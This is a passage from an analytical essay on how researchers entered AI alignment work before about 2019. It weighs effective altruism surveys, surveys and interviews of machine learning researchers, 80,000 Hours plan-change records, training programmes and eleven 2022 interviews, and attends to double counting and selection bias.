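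LessWrong's share fell quickly after that. Moss, in *EA Survey 2019*, found it level with 80,000 Hours, and by Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* personal contact and 80,000 Hours were both clearly ahead:

| Survey | People who answered | Personal contact | 80,000 Hours | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 745 of 813 | 15% | 5% | 31% |
| 2018 | 2,593 | 16% | 8% | 12% |
| 2019 | 2,137 | 14% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
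| 2020 | 1,912 | 16.3% | 12.8% | about 8% |

Each row mixes people who joined last month with people who joined ten years earlier, so grouping respondents by the year they first heard of the movement is more useful. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* did this and found that LessWrong's share of newcomers was very large until about 2015 and then declined. Its sample was different and much larger, so this finding supports the 2014 result and makes it less likely that the link on LessWrong fully explains that result. 80,000 Hours introduced 9 percent of those who first heard of the movement in 2016, 13 percent in 2017 and 25 percent in 2018.

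LessWrong's share fell partly because effective altruism was attracting more people overall. About 700 respondents had first heard of the movement in 2017, compared with a little over 200 a year in its early days. But the number who came through LessWrong also fell between 2015 and 2017, as did the number from Giving What We Can, while most other sources grew. Slate Star Codex, the blog Alexander had started in 2013, began to bring in more people at around the same time. Rethink Priorities suggested that this increase might reflect continued recruitment of rationalists who had drifted away from LessWrong, in which case the site declined faster than the community around it.

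The rise of 80,000 Hours as a first source may partly reflect how people found the survey, since a quarter of the 2020 respondents came through a link from 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers the share who first heard of effective altruism through the charity from 12.8 to about 8 percent. Rethink Priorities called this an extreme over-correction, because people who discovered the movement through 80,000 Hours are more likely to hear about a survey there. The same exclusion has less effect on the share who said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, which falls from about half to 45 percent.

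*EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, found that the share of respondents naming personal contact had reached 22.6 percent, and that recent joiners were again less likely than earlier ones to name LessWrong. Grouping respondents by the year they joined does not remove survivorship bias, because LessWrong's share among early joiners will look too large if the people it brought in stayed longer than others.

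Most of the 50 to 100 technical alignment researchers in 2019 had started work after 2014, when LessWrong was becoming a less common introduction to effective altruism. But people often start work years after they first encounter the ideas, as Neel Nanda did, so someone hired in 2018 may well have discovered the movement in 2012. LessWrong therefore probably introduced a larger share of the effective altruists working on alignment in 2019 than that year's survey would suggest.

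These surveys also contain a little evidence about the Oxford route. The listed answers in 2019 did not include MIRI or FHI, but of the 183 people who chose "other", four named FHI and two named MIRI. Few people seem to have discovered effective altruism through either institute, though many may still have discovered AI risk through *Superintelligence* after joining the movement. Even an answer of "LessWrong" could mean several things. Moss read 58 comments from people who had chosen it and found that 24 percent mentioned the Harry Potter novel, 14 percent mentioned an in-person event and another 14 percent mentioned a local group.

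### Machine learning researchers

AI Impacts first surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016 and repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. In *Some survey results!*, Grace (2017) described the first survey as being about AI timelines, meaning when machines will reach various levels of ability, but the questionnaire also covered safety. The 2023 survey was by far the largest, with 2,778 respondents, about four times as many as in 2022, because AI Impacts had expanded it from authors at two leading conferences to those at six publication venues.

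About 15 percent of those invited took part, which implies roughly 18,500 invitations. One critic of the survey pointed out that researchers who are not very concerned about AI risk may never have opened it, and would probably have answered differently.

The most relevant question opened with a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell. It combined the difficulty of specifying human values with the concern about self-preservation and resources that Bostrom raises in *Superintelligence*, and added that a system that optimises for only some of the things people care about will often push the rest to extremes. AI Impacts then asked whether this pointed to an important problem. The 1,322 people who got the question in 2023 answered:

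- not a real problem: 5%
- not an important problem: 9%
- a moderately important problem: 32%
- a very important problem: 41%
- among the most important problems in the field: 13%

Fifty-four percent of respondents thought the problem was at least very important, but only 31 percent thought working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Another 39 percent thought it was equally valuable, and 30 percent thought it was less valuable. Fifty-seven percent thought the problem was harder than others in AI.

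Seventy percent also wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The question's definition of safety research included reducing bias in AI models, making them easier to interpret and studying policies to spread the benefits of AI, so a respondent could want more of this research and have no interest in alignment.

The answers don't show how many researchers already knew the argument, since respondents had just read it. Agreeing with it in a questionnaire also takes much less commitment than changing fields. And respondents answered in late 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for about a year and AI risk was in the newspapers, so their answers are a poor guide to what machine learning researchers thought in 2015.

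Vael Gates measured exposure more directly by interviewing almost 100 AI researchers in 2022. About 76 percent had heard of AI safety in some form, but only about 40 percent had heard of AI alignment. Some of the others may have known the argument under another name. Still, an even smaller share would probably have recognised the term in the mid-2010s, when only a few dozen people worked in the field.

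Gates also went through the arguments with them and asked whether they would work on the problem. Some said they would, or had already tried. Others were interested but felt unqualified, or said they would first need to learn more, have a specific research question or see some benefit to their careers. Those who were not interested mostly had their own research priorities and did not see alignment as their problem. Some wanted examples of actual harm first. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51 percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on them.

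Many machine learning researchers had never heard the case for working on alignment, and the lack of a well-defined research problem was a serious obstacle for those who found it convincing. This suggests that they didn't stay out of the field simply because they had heard the case and rejected it. Papers such as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could help with that obstacle in a way that a philosophical book could not. But people may express interest to be polite when an interviewer cares about a subject, and doing so doesn't commit them to anything. The number of researchers who said they might work on alignment would therefore be much higher than the number who did.

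### Rates of entry and totals

The sizes of these groups matter because groups can supply the same number of alignment researchers at very different rates. If there were 3,000 active LessWrong readers and 30,000 machine learning researchers, and 50 people from each group became alignment researchers, then one LessWrong reader in 60 would have entered the field, compared with one machine learning researcher in 600.

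As with the invented book and workshop, the totals show where the field's members came from, in this case half from each group, and the rates show how likely a member of each group was to enter alignment.

Some of the gap in rates may exist because fewer machine learning researchers had heard of alignment. If only 40 percent had, as in Gates's interviews, and all 50 recruits were among them, then one in 240 of those who had heard of it entered the field. Assuming that practically every active LessWrong reader had come across the subject, the LessWrong rate would then be four times as high instead of ten.

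The result also depends on whom one counts. The LessWrong rate is six times the machine learning rate if the groups are the 3,083 people who answered the 2016 LessWrong survey and the roughly 18,500 researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023. It is almost 200 times as high if they are the 519 confirmed posters of 2011 and the 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI in Leech's upper estimate. There is no difference if 30,000 people read LessWrong regularly without ever answering a survey. LessWrong's rate seems likely to be much higher, since so few machine learning researchers worked on alignment, but nobody has measured the difference.

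LessWrong attracted people who already liked arguments about the far future and the nature of intelligence, and some of them would have come to the alignment problem anyway. A measured difference between readers and other people would therefore not measure the effect of reading the site. A funder who paid to bring in another 3,000 readers should not expect another 50 researchers, because the new readers would probably be less interested than those who found the site themselves.

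The example has so far treated the groups as separate, but they overlapped. Around 3 percent of LessWrong respondents worked in AI, so about 100 of the 3,000 readers might also be among the 30,000 machine learning researchers. Suppose 20 of the alignment researchers came from this overlap. They would be counted in both groups of 50, so the field would have 80 members instead of 100. One in five people in the overlap would have entered the field, compared with about one in 100 of the other LessWrong readers and one in 1,000 of the other machine learning researchers. The figure of 20 is invented, but a pattern like this is plausible because the readers who already worked in AI had both the motive and the training. A survey that made those 20 people choose between LessWrong and machine learning would record only one of the two influences that brought them into the field.

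## Records of career advisers and training programmes

Career advisers and training programmes count how many of the people they helped changed their career plans, while surveys ask a group of people what influenced them. The advisers' and programmes' records are often more specific than survey answers, because an adviser may know which article someone read and whom they met afterwards. But organisations keep these records largely to show donors that their work is effective, so they have a reason to count generously.

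80,000 Hours has published detailed records of this kind. 80,000 Hours (2020) said it delayed its 2019 review until some of its largest donors had replied, so that other supporters would know its financial position before it asked them for money. According to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy gave half of the money the charity raised that year. Open Philanthropy later ran the two surveys in which the charity did well.

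### How 80,000 Hours scored its influence

80,000 Hours counted a "significant plan change" when someone told the charity that they had switched career plans because of it and expected to do more good as a result. Staff then rated the change by how much extra good they thought the charity had caused, allowing for the chance that the person would have switched anyway. The ratings were originally 0.1, 1 and 10. In 2017 the charity added 100 and 1,000 because it thought some changes rated 10 were worth far more than ten changes rated 1.

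In an appendix to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours gave typical examples of how it rated the changes people made. Pledging a tenth of one's income to charity might earn a 1, and starting graduate school to work on AI safety might earn a 10. A rating of 100 required a promising position in one of the charity's priority careers, such as AI strategy researcher at FHI or OpenAI. Ten changes rated 10 were supposed to be worth about as much as one rated 100.

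The main review, by 80,000 Hours (2019), gives these totals for all fields together:

| Year recorded | Rated 1 | Rated 10 | Rated 100 | Rated 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2014 | 57 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 2015 | 144 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 2016 | 653 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| 2017 | 632 | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 2018 | 487 | 38 | 10 | 0 |

The charity recorded each change under the year it learned of it. People who earned a 10 had typically been using the website for about two years by then, so the 2017 figure mostly reflects people who began using it around 2015.

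The totals also depend on how actively 80,000 Hours sought reports of plan changes. In 2018 it removed several survey appeals from its website, and the number of people filling in its impact surveys fell from 6,680 to 3,909. The charity thought this was the main reason it also recorded fewer changes rated 1. Its *End of year update on plan changes* attributes 59 percent of the points recorded in 2016 to online tools, workshops and coaching. Many people therefore reported their change of plan while using the charity's services, when they were probably most inclined to credit it.

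### How many changes were into AI safety

Few of the early career changes that 80,000 Hours recorded involved AI. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* covers 107 people, 39 of whom were "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate). Of the 32 changes that 80,000 Hours (2016) rated 10 in 2015 and 2016, half were moves to effective altruist organisations. Two people went into AI safety research, one into building up the field, and one into graduate study in machine learning.

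By then 80,000 Hours was looking for alignment researchers. In 2015 it published a guide to the career. Through a form on its website, it found 46 people who had studied a relevant technical subject, worried about existential risk, wanted to do alignment research and had changed their plans because of the charity. It found them a mentor, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who had been at FHI. By December 2016, one of the 46 had a job at a leading AI company and another had joined a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

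In 2017, 80,000 Hours stopped giving workshops and put its effort into individual coaching, with technical AI safety as its largest focus. At the end of that year, it reported that more than 15 people were in graduate school aiming at technical safety research because of its help. One had published a safety paper and three were working on their own.

If all fifteen people had been doing alignment research full time in 2019, they would have made up 15 to 30 percent of the field's 50 to 100 researchers. Their actual share was probably much lower, since doctorates take years and some students change direction. On its scale, the charity counted ten such students as worth about one person already in a promising position.

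More than half of the people who switched to technical safety in 2017 were in their early or mid twenties, had a quantitative degree, and had come across effective altruism without becoming active in it. They found the charity's articles on AI safety more concrete about what to do next than other material, and applied for coaching. The coaches gave them a reading list and introduced them to researchers.

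These people came to 80,000 Hours after they had already encountered effective altruism, when they were deciding whether they could do the work themselves. The appendix to the 2018 review shows the same pattern across all fields. Of 51 people with changes rated 10 who told 80,000 Hours how they had discovered it, 18 had come through the effective altruism community and only 9 through the charity's online promotion.

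The charity also asked what had mattered most in causing the change. Among 81 people with changes rated 10, 37 named its online research and 26 its one-on-one advice. Among 13 people with changes rated 100, two named the research, five the advice and four a conversation with someone in the community. This second group is small and covers every field, but its answers fit with the large role of personal contact in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey. The charity also concluded that almost all of its most valuable changes had involved meeting or talking to people.

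### The advice to take a doctorate

80,000 Hours told most people who wanted to do technical alignment research to get a doctorate in machine learning. *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an episode of the charity's podcast, gave an unusually detailed version of this advice. Leike, then a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team, recommended a degree in computer science and mathematics, and harder courses over easier ones. He advised students to publish at least one paper before applying for a doctorate, choose a supervisor with plenty of time for them, go to the leading conferences to meet their future colleagues, and then get a job.

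The same episode opened with an invitation to apply for Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference. A listener who followed both suggestions would have joined the community while training in academia.

80,000 Hours was less sure how good at machine learning people needed to be. In early 2018, senior people in AI safety told the charity that a candidate should be able to get into one of the world's top three doctoral programmes in the subject. Its published advice said the top ten, and the number of highly rated changes into technical AI research fell after it adopted the stricter requirement. The charity conceded in *Our mistakes* that some people it had advised in 2017 were still following the older, looser recommendation. It added that machine learning was also good preparation for AI policy, engineering or earning to give.

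Zac Kenton's career shows how this advice complicates a count of routes into the field, because his publications alone would show only the academic part of his route. In 2016 he was a doctoral student in theoretical physics in London and planned to stay in academia. He discovered effective altruism through the 80,000 Hours career guide, became involved in the community and decided to move towards AI safety. He worked as a data scientist at a company where some colleagues shared his interest, and an 80,000 Hours adviser introduced him to safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning. By the end of 2018 he was a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at Oxford, based at FHI.

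Chris Cundy had expected to do a doctorate in physics. At Cambridge he helped to run the 80,000 Hours student group and spent a lot of time with its head, Adam Gleave, who was taking a master's degree in computer science. Cundy became convinced that AI safety was a real problem, then that his own skills could help, and moved to machine learning. He too would count towards the academic pathway in a list of researchers by degree. Some of the field's machine learning doctorates therefore resulted from the community's advice and are not evidence against its influence.

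University staff sometimes helped persuade people to enter the field as well as training them for it. Frances Ding, a Harvard undergraduate who had planned to go to medical school, first encountered effective altruism at a student event in 2014. She credited 80,000 Hours with making her question that plan, but her professors also influenced her by telling her that alignment was a practical career.

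### Programmes for new researchers

Several organisations let people try the research before committing to it. MIRI held workshops on its mathematical problems and, with CFAR, ran a Summer Fellows Program from 2015. CHAI took interns. In 2018, FHI started its Research Scholars Programme and volunteers started AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on a research question.

Alumni numbers from these programmes can include people outside alignment, because some of the programmes were never meant only for alignment researchers. Two of the FHI scholars in 80,000 Hours' case studies worked on other things. One was a doctor who moved into preventing pandemics, and the other had a doctorate in the philosophy of quantum mechanics and took up the ethics and governance of AI. CFAR's ordinary workshops drew people from many different careers.

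*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audits 17 programmes, most of which opened after 2020. It does not cover programmes run by MIRI, CFAR, CHAI or FHI. AI Safety Camp, the oldest of the 17, has run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full.

The assessors warned against reading too much into the camp's own headline figure, because the camp recruits people who are already interested in AI safety, and alumni who seem to have moved suddenly into research might have done so without it. The same objection applies to MIRI's summer programme or an internship at CHAI, since few people would spend a summer on alignment without some prior interest. These programmes probably did more to give people skills, confidence and colleagues than to introduce them to the problem.

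### Several organisations, one researcher

Researchers often passed through more than one of these organisations, so adding up the organisations' success stories would count some people more than once. Neel Nanda, for example, went through six organisations and groups, from a rationality camp to an internship at CHAI, and each could truthfully say that it had helped him.

Even careful addition can count the same career change twice or not at all. In a footnote to its 2018 appendix, 80,000 Hours describes an imaginary woman, Sally, whose change of career is worth 50 units of good. Group A spends 49 hours helping her and group B spends one. If she needed both groups, the change would not have happened if either had been absent, so each gets credit for all 50 units, for a total of 100. If either group's help would have been enough, the change would have happened without the other, so neither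 gets any credit.

Splitting the credit equally would give each group 25 units in both cases and make the total correct. But donors need to know that closing one group would lose everything in the first case and nothing in the second, and an equal split would hide that. 80,000 Hours wrote that it had considered other ways of sharing credit and found major drawbacks in each.

The problem affected more than one charity. 80,000 Hours reported in 2017 that CFAR had also adopted plan changes as a measure. The two organisations had overlapping audiences. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Holton describes MATS as the next step for many people who have been through AI Safety Camp, and concludes that dividing each programme's cost by the number of researchers it produces does not give a clean comparison.

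Suppose five organisations each report 20 new researchers by 2019, and each researcher appears on an average of 2.5 of their lists. The reports would add up to 100 people, the higher estimate for the whole field, but would include only 40 different people.

### What would have happened anyway

80,000 Hours said its discount for changes that would have happened anyway could be 80 percent or more in some cases and 20 percent or less in others. It also tried to distinguish changes it caused from those it sped up, because many of its users already knew effective altruists who might have persuaded them a year or two later.

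A few people estimated how likely they would have been to follow the same path without 80,000 Hours. Michael Page, a lawyer who donated most of his income, left his job to work at CEA after reading an article by 80,000 Hours, and later advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. In 2016 he told the charity that without it there was a 75 percent chance he would still be earning to give, and a 50 percent chance that he would be doing so in five years. On those figures, the charity may only have brought his move forward, and he later estimated that it did so by about two years. A New Zealand civil servant who had moved to Washington for a security studies degree thought there was a less than 50 percent chance he would have done so without the charity.

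Neither man did technical alignment research. Cundy, who hoped to do so, gave no number. He said he might have come to worry about existential risk some other way, because the ideas were already on the internet, but he thought 80,000 Hours had made it significantly more likely that he would.

These estimates provide some evidence, but people can't observe what they would have done otherwise, and they may be generous to an organisation that has just helped them. In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, asked some of the people behind the top-rated changes in the 2018 review more detailed questions about what would have happened without the charity. Some of them gave it a much smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the charity's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

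80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found that year, and said it had been "overly credulous" about how easily it could change careers. It had been too optimistic especially about people with existing ties to effective altruism, because that community often helps people change careers without the charity's involvement. Five career changes rated 100 or more failed its new standard, and it had recorded only 21 at that level by the end of 2018.

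80,000 Hours replaced the points with two counts, one of "top" changes that staff investigate closely and one of changes that meet set criteria. Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review — November 2020*, reported a net gain of 11 top changes and 188 criteria-based changes. Todd also judged that the charity had caused fewer changes in 2018 or 2019 than in 2017, even though 2018 was the record year for changes rated 100. His best explanation was that the charity's audience grew so fast between 2015 and 2017 that the charity reached many people who were ready to be persuaded. If so, 80,000 Hours could have brought in a noticeable share of the researchers who arrived in the late 2010s, but it can explain very little about how those already working in 2014 entered the field.

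A comparison group would provide stronger evidence of a programme's effect than any interview. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes in the audit had published such a comparison, although each rejects most of its applicants and could find out what became of them. She suggests checking whether applicants who narrowly won a place are more likely than those who narrowly missed one to be working full time on AI safety 18 months later. The two groups should be similar, because selectors are poor at ranking applicants whose scores are close. 80,000 Hours had a possible comparison group in 2018, when it advised 217 people and had more than 1,000 on its waiting list in December. Comparing equally strong candidates among those it advised and those on the waiting list would have shown how many moved into AI safety without the advice.

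Ryan Kidd of MATS, which opened after the period in question, answered this criticism by saying that MATS mainly aims to get strong people into the field sooner, including some who would have entered anyway. He cited a survey in which 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Thomas-Walters had already objected to combining those two answers. She also pointed out that 30 percent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were already determined to do this work.

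MATS's side argued against the suggestion that it choose among its best applicants at random, saying that there may be only a few years left before AI matches human abilities and that a weaker cohort would be too great a loss. That is an argument against running an experiment now, but not against tracing the people whom the programmes of the 2010s turned away. Those groups were so small, though, that several organisations would have to pool their old application records.

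## Eleven researchers interviewed in 2022, counted in three ways

*How to become an AI safety researcher* (2022) reports interviews with eleven people. An interview can cover everything from the first essay to the first job, while the records of an adviser or a training programme cover only the part of someone's career that involved that organisation. Eleven cases are also few enough to go through one by one and see how much the ranking of routes depends on what one counts.

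### The interviews

Nonlinear, a small organisation in the effective altruism movement, ran the project. The idea came from an 80,000 Hours podcast episode in which two researchers told their own stories. The interviewer wanted a larger sample. The eleven worked in various organisations, roles and subfields. The post gives no method for choosing them, but warns that they are not a random sample and that survivorship bias may affect the results.

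The interviewer wanted to help people considering a career in the field, so much of the post is about skills, such as which mathematics to learn and how to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing. A follow-up post, *What is it like doing AI safety work*, describes the working days of ten of the same people and what they liked and disliked about the job. Each person's route into the field gets only a paragraph, mostly in the interviewer's words. Only some of these paragraphs separate the person's first encounter with AI risk from their reason for working on it.

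All eleven had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often computer science or mathematics, and ten had at least begun a doctorate. All were at least familiar with effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in one or both. Three said *Superintelligence* had particularly influenced their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of 80,000 Hours' writing. Many had been through a programme at MIRI, CHAI or FHI.

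One commenter doubted that so many safety researchers had begun doctorates, looked up the staff of three organisations, and counted one in eight at Redwood Research, five in eleven at MIRI and half at the Alignment Research Center. Another commenter had surveyed 24 technical staff at the AI company Anthropic and found that twelve had doctorates, nine of them in physics and none in machine learning. Of the four, only MIRI existed in the field's early years, and its figure suggests that the interviews overstate how common doctorates were among the theorists.

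The finding about community ties is also weaker evidence than it looks. By 2022, anyone who had spent a few years in AI safety would have met effective altruists and rationalists at work, so knowing the community when interviewed doesn't show that it brought someone into the field. At least one of the eleven was introduced through a university research centre.

### The eleven paths

The first three columns after the names are based on the interview summaries, with a few details from the researchers' own writing and professional profiles. The dates are approximate and come from several sources. A blank means the account has nothing for that column, or too little to date the person's start.

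| Researcher | First exposure | Deciding influence | Training route | Began alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Rationalist community, at university | His own interest in agency | First degree, then a data science job | 2019 |
| Alex Turner | Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel | *Superintelligence* | Doctorate in AI | 2018 |
| Vael Gates | CHAI | | Doctorate in neuroscience | |
| Justin Shovelain | Writing by Yudkowsky and others on the SL4 mailing list | | Computer science, mathematics and physics; unfinished doctorate | Before 2013 |
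| William Saunders | Rationalist and effective altruist writing | | Master's in computer science, Google, unfinished doctorate in machine learning | 2015 to 2020 |
| Ondrej Bajgar | *Wait But Why* article | Machine learning conferences | Mathematics degree, then machine learning at IBM | 2018 to 2020 |
| Dan Hendrycks | | Advice from Bastian Stern | Doctorate in computer science | |
| Ethan Perez | 80,000 Hours | The paper "AI Safety via Debate" | Doctorate, after a first machine learning project | 2018 or later |
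| Stephen Casper | Effective altruism, at school | *Superintelligence* | Statistics and machine learning, then a doctorate | |
| Scott Emmons | Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics* | *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours | Mathematics and computer science, then a doctorate | |
| Ramana Kumar | LessWrong | | Doctorate in computer science | 2015 |

The post's short summary of Wentworth's career is easy to misread as saying that he left his job, attended MIRI's summer fellowship and won a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund all in 2018. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth writes that he left his job in late 2018, tried several things over the next year and got his first grant in late 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) lists the $30,000 grant in its November 2019 payout. The misreading is off by only a year, but it makes Wentworth seem well established by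 2019, when he was just starting.

According to Kumar's summary, he began reading LessWrong "when it was getting started in 2008". The site opened in 2009, so he may have read Yudkowsky's essays on *Overcoming Bias* first, or he may have the date wrong by a year. He was doing a doctorate on machine-checked proofs when he applied to a MIRI workshop, where he met future collaborators. One was Benya Fallenstein, whom MIRI (2014) announced as a new researcher that March. The Future of Life Institute recommended $36,750 for their project, according to its profile *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016), and a reply to reviewers in Open Philanthropy's grant files dates the project to 2015. Kumar later joined DeepMind's safety team in its second round of hiring.

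Kumar and Fallenstein presented a poster, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, at a conference on beneficial AI in January 2017. It lists Kumar's affiliations as an Australian research agency and a university, but his email address is at MIRI's domain. A historian could use the poster to place him on either the academic or the community pathway.

### Three rankings

The table below gives each person one point per column, split evenly if their account names two routes. SL4, a mailing list on AI and the far future that predates LessWrong, counts toward LessWrong because Shovelain was reading Yudkowsky there. Tim Urban's *Wait But Why* article counts toward Oxford because it drew heavily on Bostrom.

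| Route | First exposure | Deciding influence | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, MIRI and the rationalist community | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective altruism | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Bostrom and FHI | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Universities and machine learning | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| The person's own interest | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not stated | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Among the eleven researchers, LessWrong was the most common first exposure, Bostrom the most common deciding influence, and universities and machine learning the most common training. A writer could truthfully cite the same eleven people for any of the three popular accounts of where the field came from.

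Only the training result is secure, and it depends on taking training to mean general technical skills. Even Wentworth, who never went to graduate school, says his undergraduate courses looked a lot like a doctoral programme. Seven of the eleven also attended a programme or workshop at MIRI, CHAI or FHI, where they could learn about alignment itself. Four of the seven went to MIRI, more than went to either of the others. If the column counted only specialised training, MIRI would come first.

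LessWrong's lead in first exposure depends on how one blank entry, Hendrycks's, is filled. Hendrycks worked exceptionally hard after reading Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* at school. In his first year at university, he chose AI over financial trading because Bastian Stern suggested it. Stern later worked at Open Philanthropy, so the table counts his advice under effective altruism, but the summary doesn't say whether he mentioned risks from AI. If he did, and Hendrycks had not heard of them before, effective altruism would tie with LessWrong at 4.5.

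Bostrom's lead in the middle column is just as fragile. The column is blank for Gates, Shovelain, Saunders and Kumar, who have no stated deciding influence. One could assume that whatever introduced them to the problem also persuaded them. This is plausible for Shovelain, who chose his university courses to help him reduce existential risk. Filling all four blanks this way would put universities and machine learning first with 3 points, Bostrom and LessWrong tied at 2.5, and effective altruism at 2.

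### Turner, Gates and Bajgar

According to the 2022 summary, Alex Turner read the Harry Potter novel in 2016 and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2017, during his doctorate. Bostrom's book convinced him that AI safety was a big problem. He then studied the mathematics on MIRI's reading list, got to know safety researchers and won an internship at CHAI in 2018.

In *Swimming Upstream*, a post he wrote in 2018 while the change was happening, Turner gave the credit very differently and didn't mention *Superintelligence*. He traced nearly every change he had made in recent months to Yudkowsky's essays, and said he had consciously used them at the time rather than fitting them to the story afterwards. He also described a car ride with Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, whom he had told about his preparations for safety work. His doctoral research was then in computational chemistry, and she asked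 him, "Why are you working on molecules, then?" He wrote that the question changed the course of his career.

The two accounts are compatible. Bostrom may have persuaded Turner that the problem was serious, and Salamon may have persuaded him to stop putting off work on it. Either could be called a "deciding influence", and an interviewer who asks for one will get whichever the person thinks of first. Turner wrote the 2018 account at the time, which is an advantage, but he wrote it for LessWrong readers, who would enjoy hearing that the essays had influenced him. If his point moved from Bostrom to the rationalist community, Bostrom would have 1.5, behind universities and machine learning.

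Turner also needed a university that would let him change direction. His adviser disagreed with him about how important it was to prepare for more advanced AI, and if he left the lab, he would lose a paid position and have no promise of funding after the summer. He asked CFAR staff and alumni for advice. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he recalls deciding he would rather be expelled than miss the internship. He found a new adviser, and CHAI (2018) lists him among its participants at an alignment workshop that August.

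Vael Gates, who later interviewed AI researchers about safety, took the opposite route, from a university centre to the community. Gates began a neuroscience doctorate at Berkeley in 2016, and an interest in computer models of thought led them to CHAI. Through CHAI they met effective altruists and rationalists and learned about AI safety. If a survey asked only whether Gates belonged to the community, its results would attribute their entry to the community rather than to CHAI.

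Gates did one technical safety project during the doctorate and told the interviewer that they should not be considered an AI safety researcher. Stanford HAI's *Vael Gates* (2021) describes Gates's plans for an ethnography of AI researchers, and FAR.AI's profile says they later founded a nonprofit that supports machine learning researchers interested in safety. Leaving Gates out would lower the total to ten and remove the only researcher whose first exposure to the field came through a university research centre.

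Ondrej Bajgar read Tim Urban's article as a mathematics student and became convinced that AI would be extremely important. He taught himself machine learning, though not safety, and took a job at IBM. He went to the big AI conferences for work and gradually became worried that the field was moving fast and that few people were paying attention to the long-term effects. He joined FHI's Research Scholars Programme, and two years later began a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford.

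The table counts Bajgar's first exposure under Bostrom and his deciding influence under machine learning. Both choices are debatable. The summary doesn't say that he had read Bostrom. The article may have prepared him to notice what was missing at the conferences, since most people who attended them did not join FHI. But the article alone did not lead him to work on safety, and he spent years building ordinary AI systems after reading it.

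### Who was early

Shovelain, Kumar and Turner had all started well before the end of 2019. Shovelain was reading about AI risk by around 2003 and joined the Singularity Institute's fellows programme before the institute changed its name in 2013. He later moved from technical research to strategy. Saunders had almost certainly started before the end of 2019 too. He dates his time at OpenAI from 2021, and before that he attended MIRI's summer programme, interned at FHI, started a doctorate and worked at the research organisation Ought.

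The others are harder to place. Wentworth only just qualifies. Bajgar joined FHI's programme in 2018 at the earliest, because it opened that year, and the debate paper that drew Perez towards safety is also from 2018. Hendrycks was close to finishing his doctorate in 2022, so he had probably begun by about 2018. The summaries give no dates for Casper or Emmons, who were both still doctoral students in 2022 and are the most likely to have entered the field too late to qualify.

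Casper and Emmons are also two of the three who credited *Superintelligence*. Without them, only Turner remains, and Turner's own account from 2018 doesn't mention the book. All four people who were clearly early first encountered the subject through Yudkowsky's work or rationalist writing, in Saunders's case alongside effective altruist material. This is consistent with the surveys of effective altruists, in which the share of newcomers who came through LessWrong fell after about 2015. But four people are too few to confirm the pattern, and Shovelain and Kumar could not have discovered the subject through *Superintelligence* because they had already been reading about it for years when the book was published in 2014.

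The full sample doesn't give precise percentages either. Even if the interviewer had drawn the eleven names at random, three mentions of *Superintelligence* would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 6 to 61 percent, using a 95 percent interval. Eleven out of eleven with ties to the community would be consistent with a share as low as 72 percent. Selection bias is probably a bigger problem than random error, since Nonlinear, like Open Philanthropy, was likely to find people with ties to effective altruism. When a reader suggested a follow-up quantitative survey, the interviewer liked the idea but had no plans for one and worried about sending safety researchers too many surveys.

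Small samples are better at showing that something happens than how often it happens. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts about risk and strategy, found more opposition to the field's standard views than its interviewer had expected. That is good evidence that experts disagree, whatever the exact proportions. Gates's case is enough to show that a university can introduce someone to the community, and Wentworth's shows that a person can do alignment research without going to graduate school.

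### Hyvärinen's three replies

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a data scientist who helped to run Finland's effective altruism group, asked the narrower question of what had originally convinced people who had worked in machine learning before they became interested in AI safety. In Hyvärinen (2022), *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, she describes looking for such people in the chat channel of an online AI safety course she was taking. Three people met her criteria and replied. They had first heard of AI safety through 80,000 Hours or LessWrong, but all three said *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them.

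This matches the split between first exposure and deciding influence in the interviews, and it suggests that the book could persuade technically trained people. But hundreds of people were taking the course, and not all of them introduced themselves on the channel. Even in a random sample, three out of three would be consistent with a true share as low as 29 percent. The three were also taking the course in the early 2020s and were not necessarily alignment researchers.

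A reader who had answered Hyvärinen's message commented that they had not mentioned *Superintelligence* at all, and wondered whether they did not meet her criteria. Hyvärinen explained that she had left them out because she understood that they became interested in AI safety before working in machine learning. The reader had in fact studied a little AI at university first, and had read the book and liked it. Hyvärinen said that if she had known this, she could have reported four out of four, or three out of four if the book had not really influenced them.

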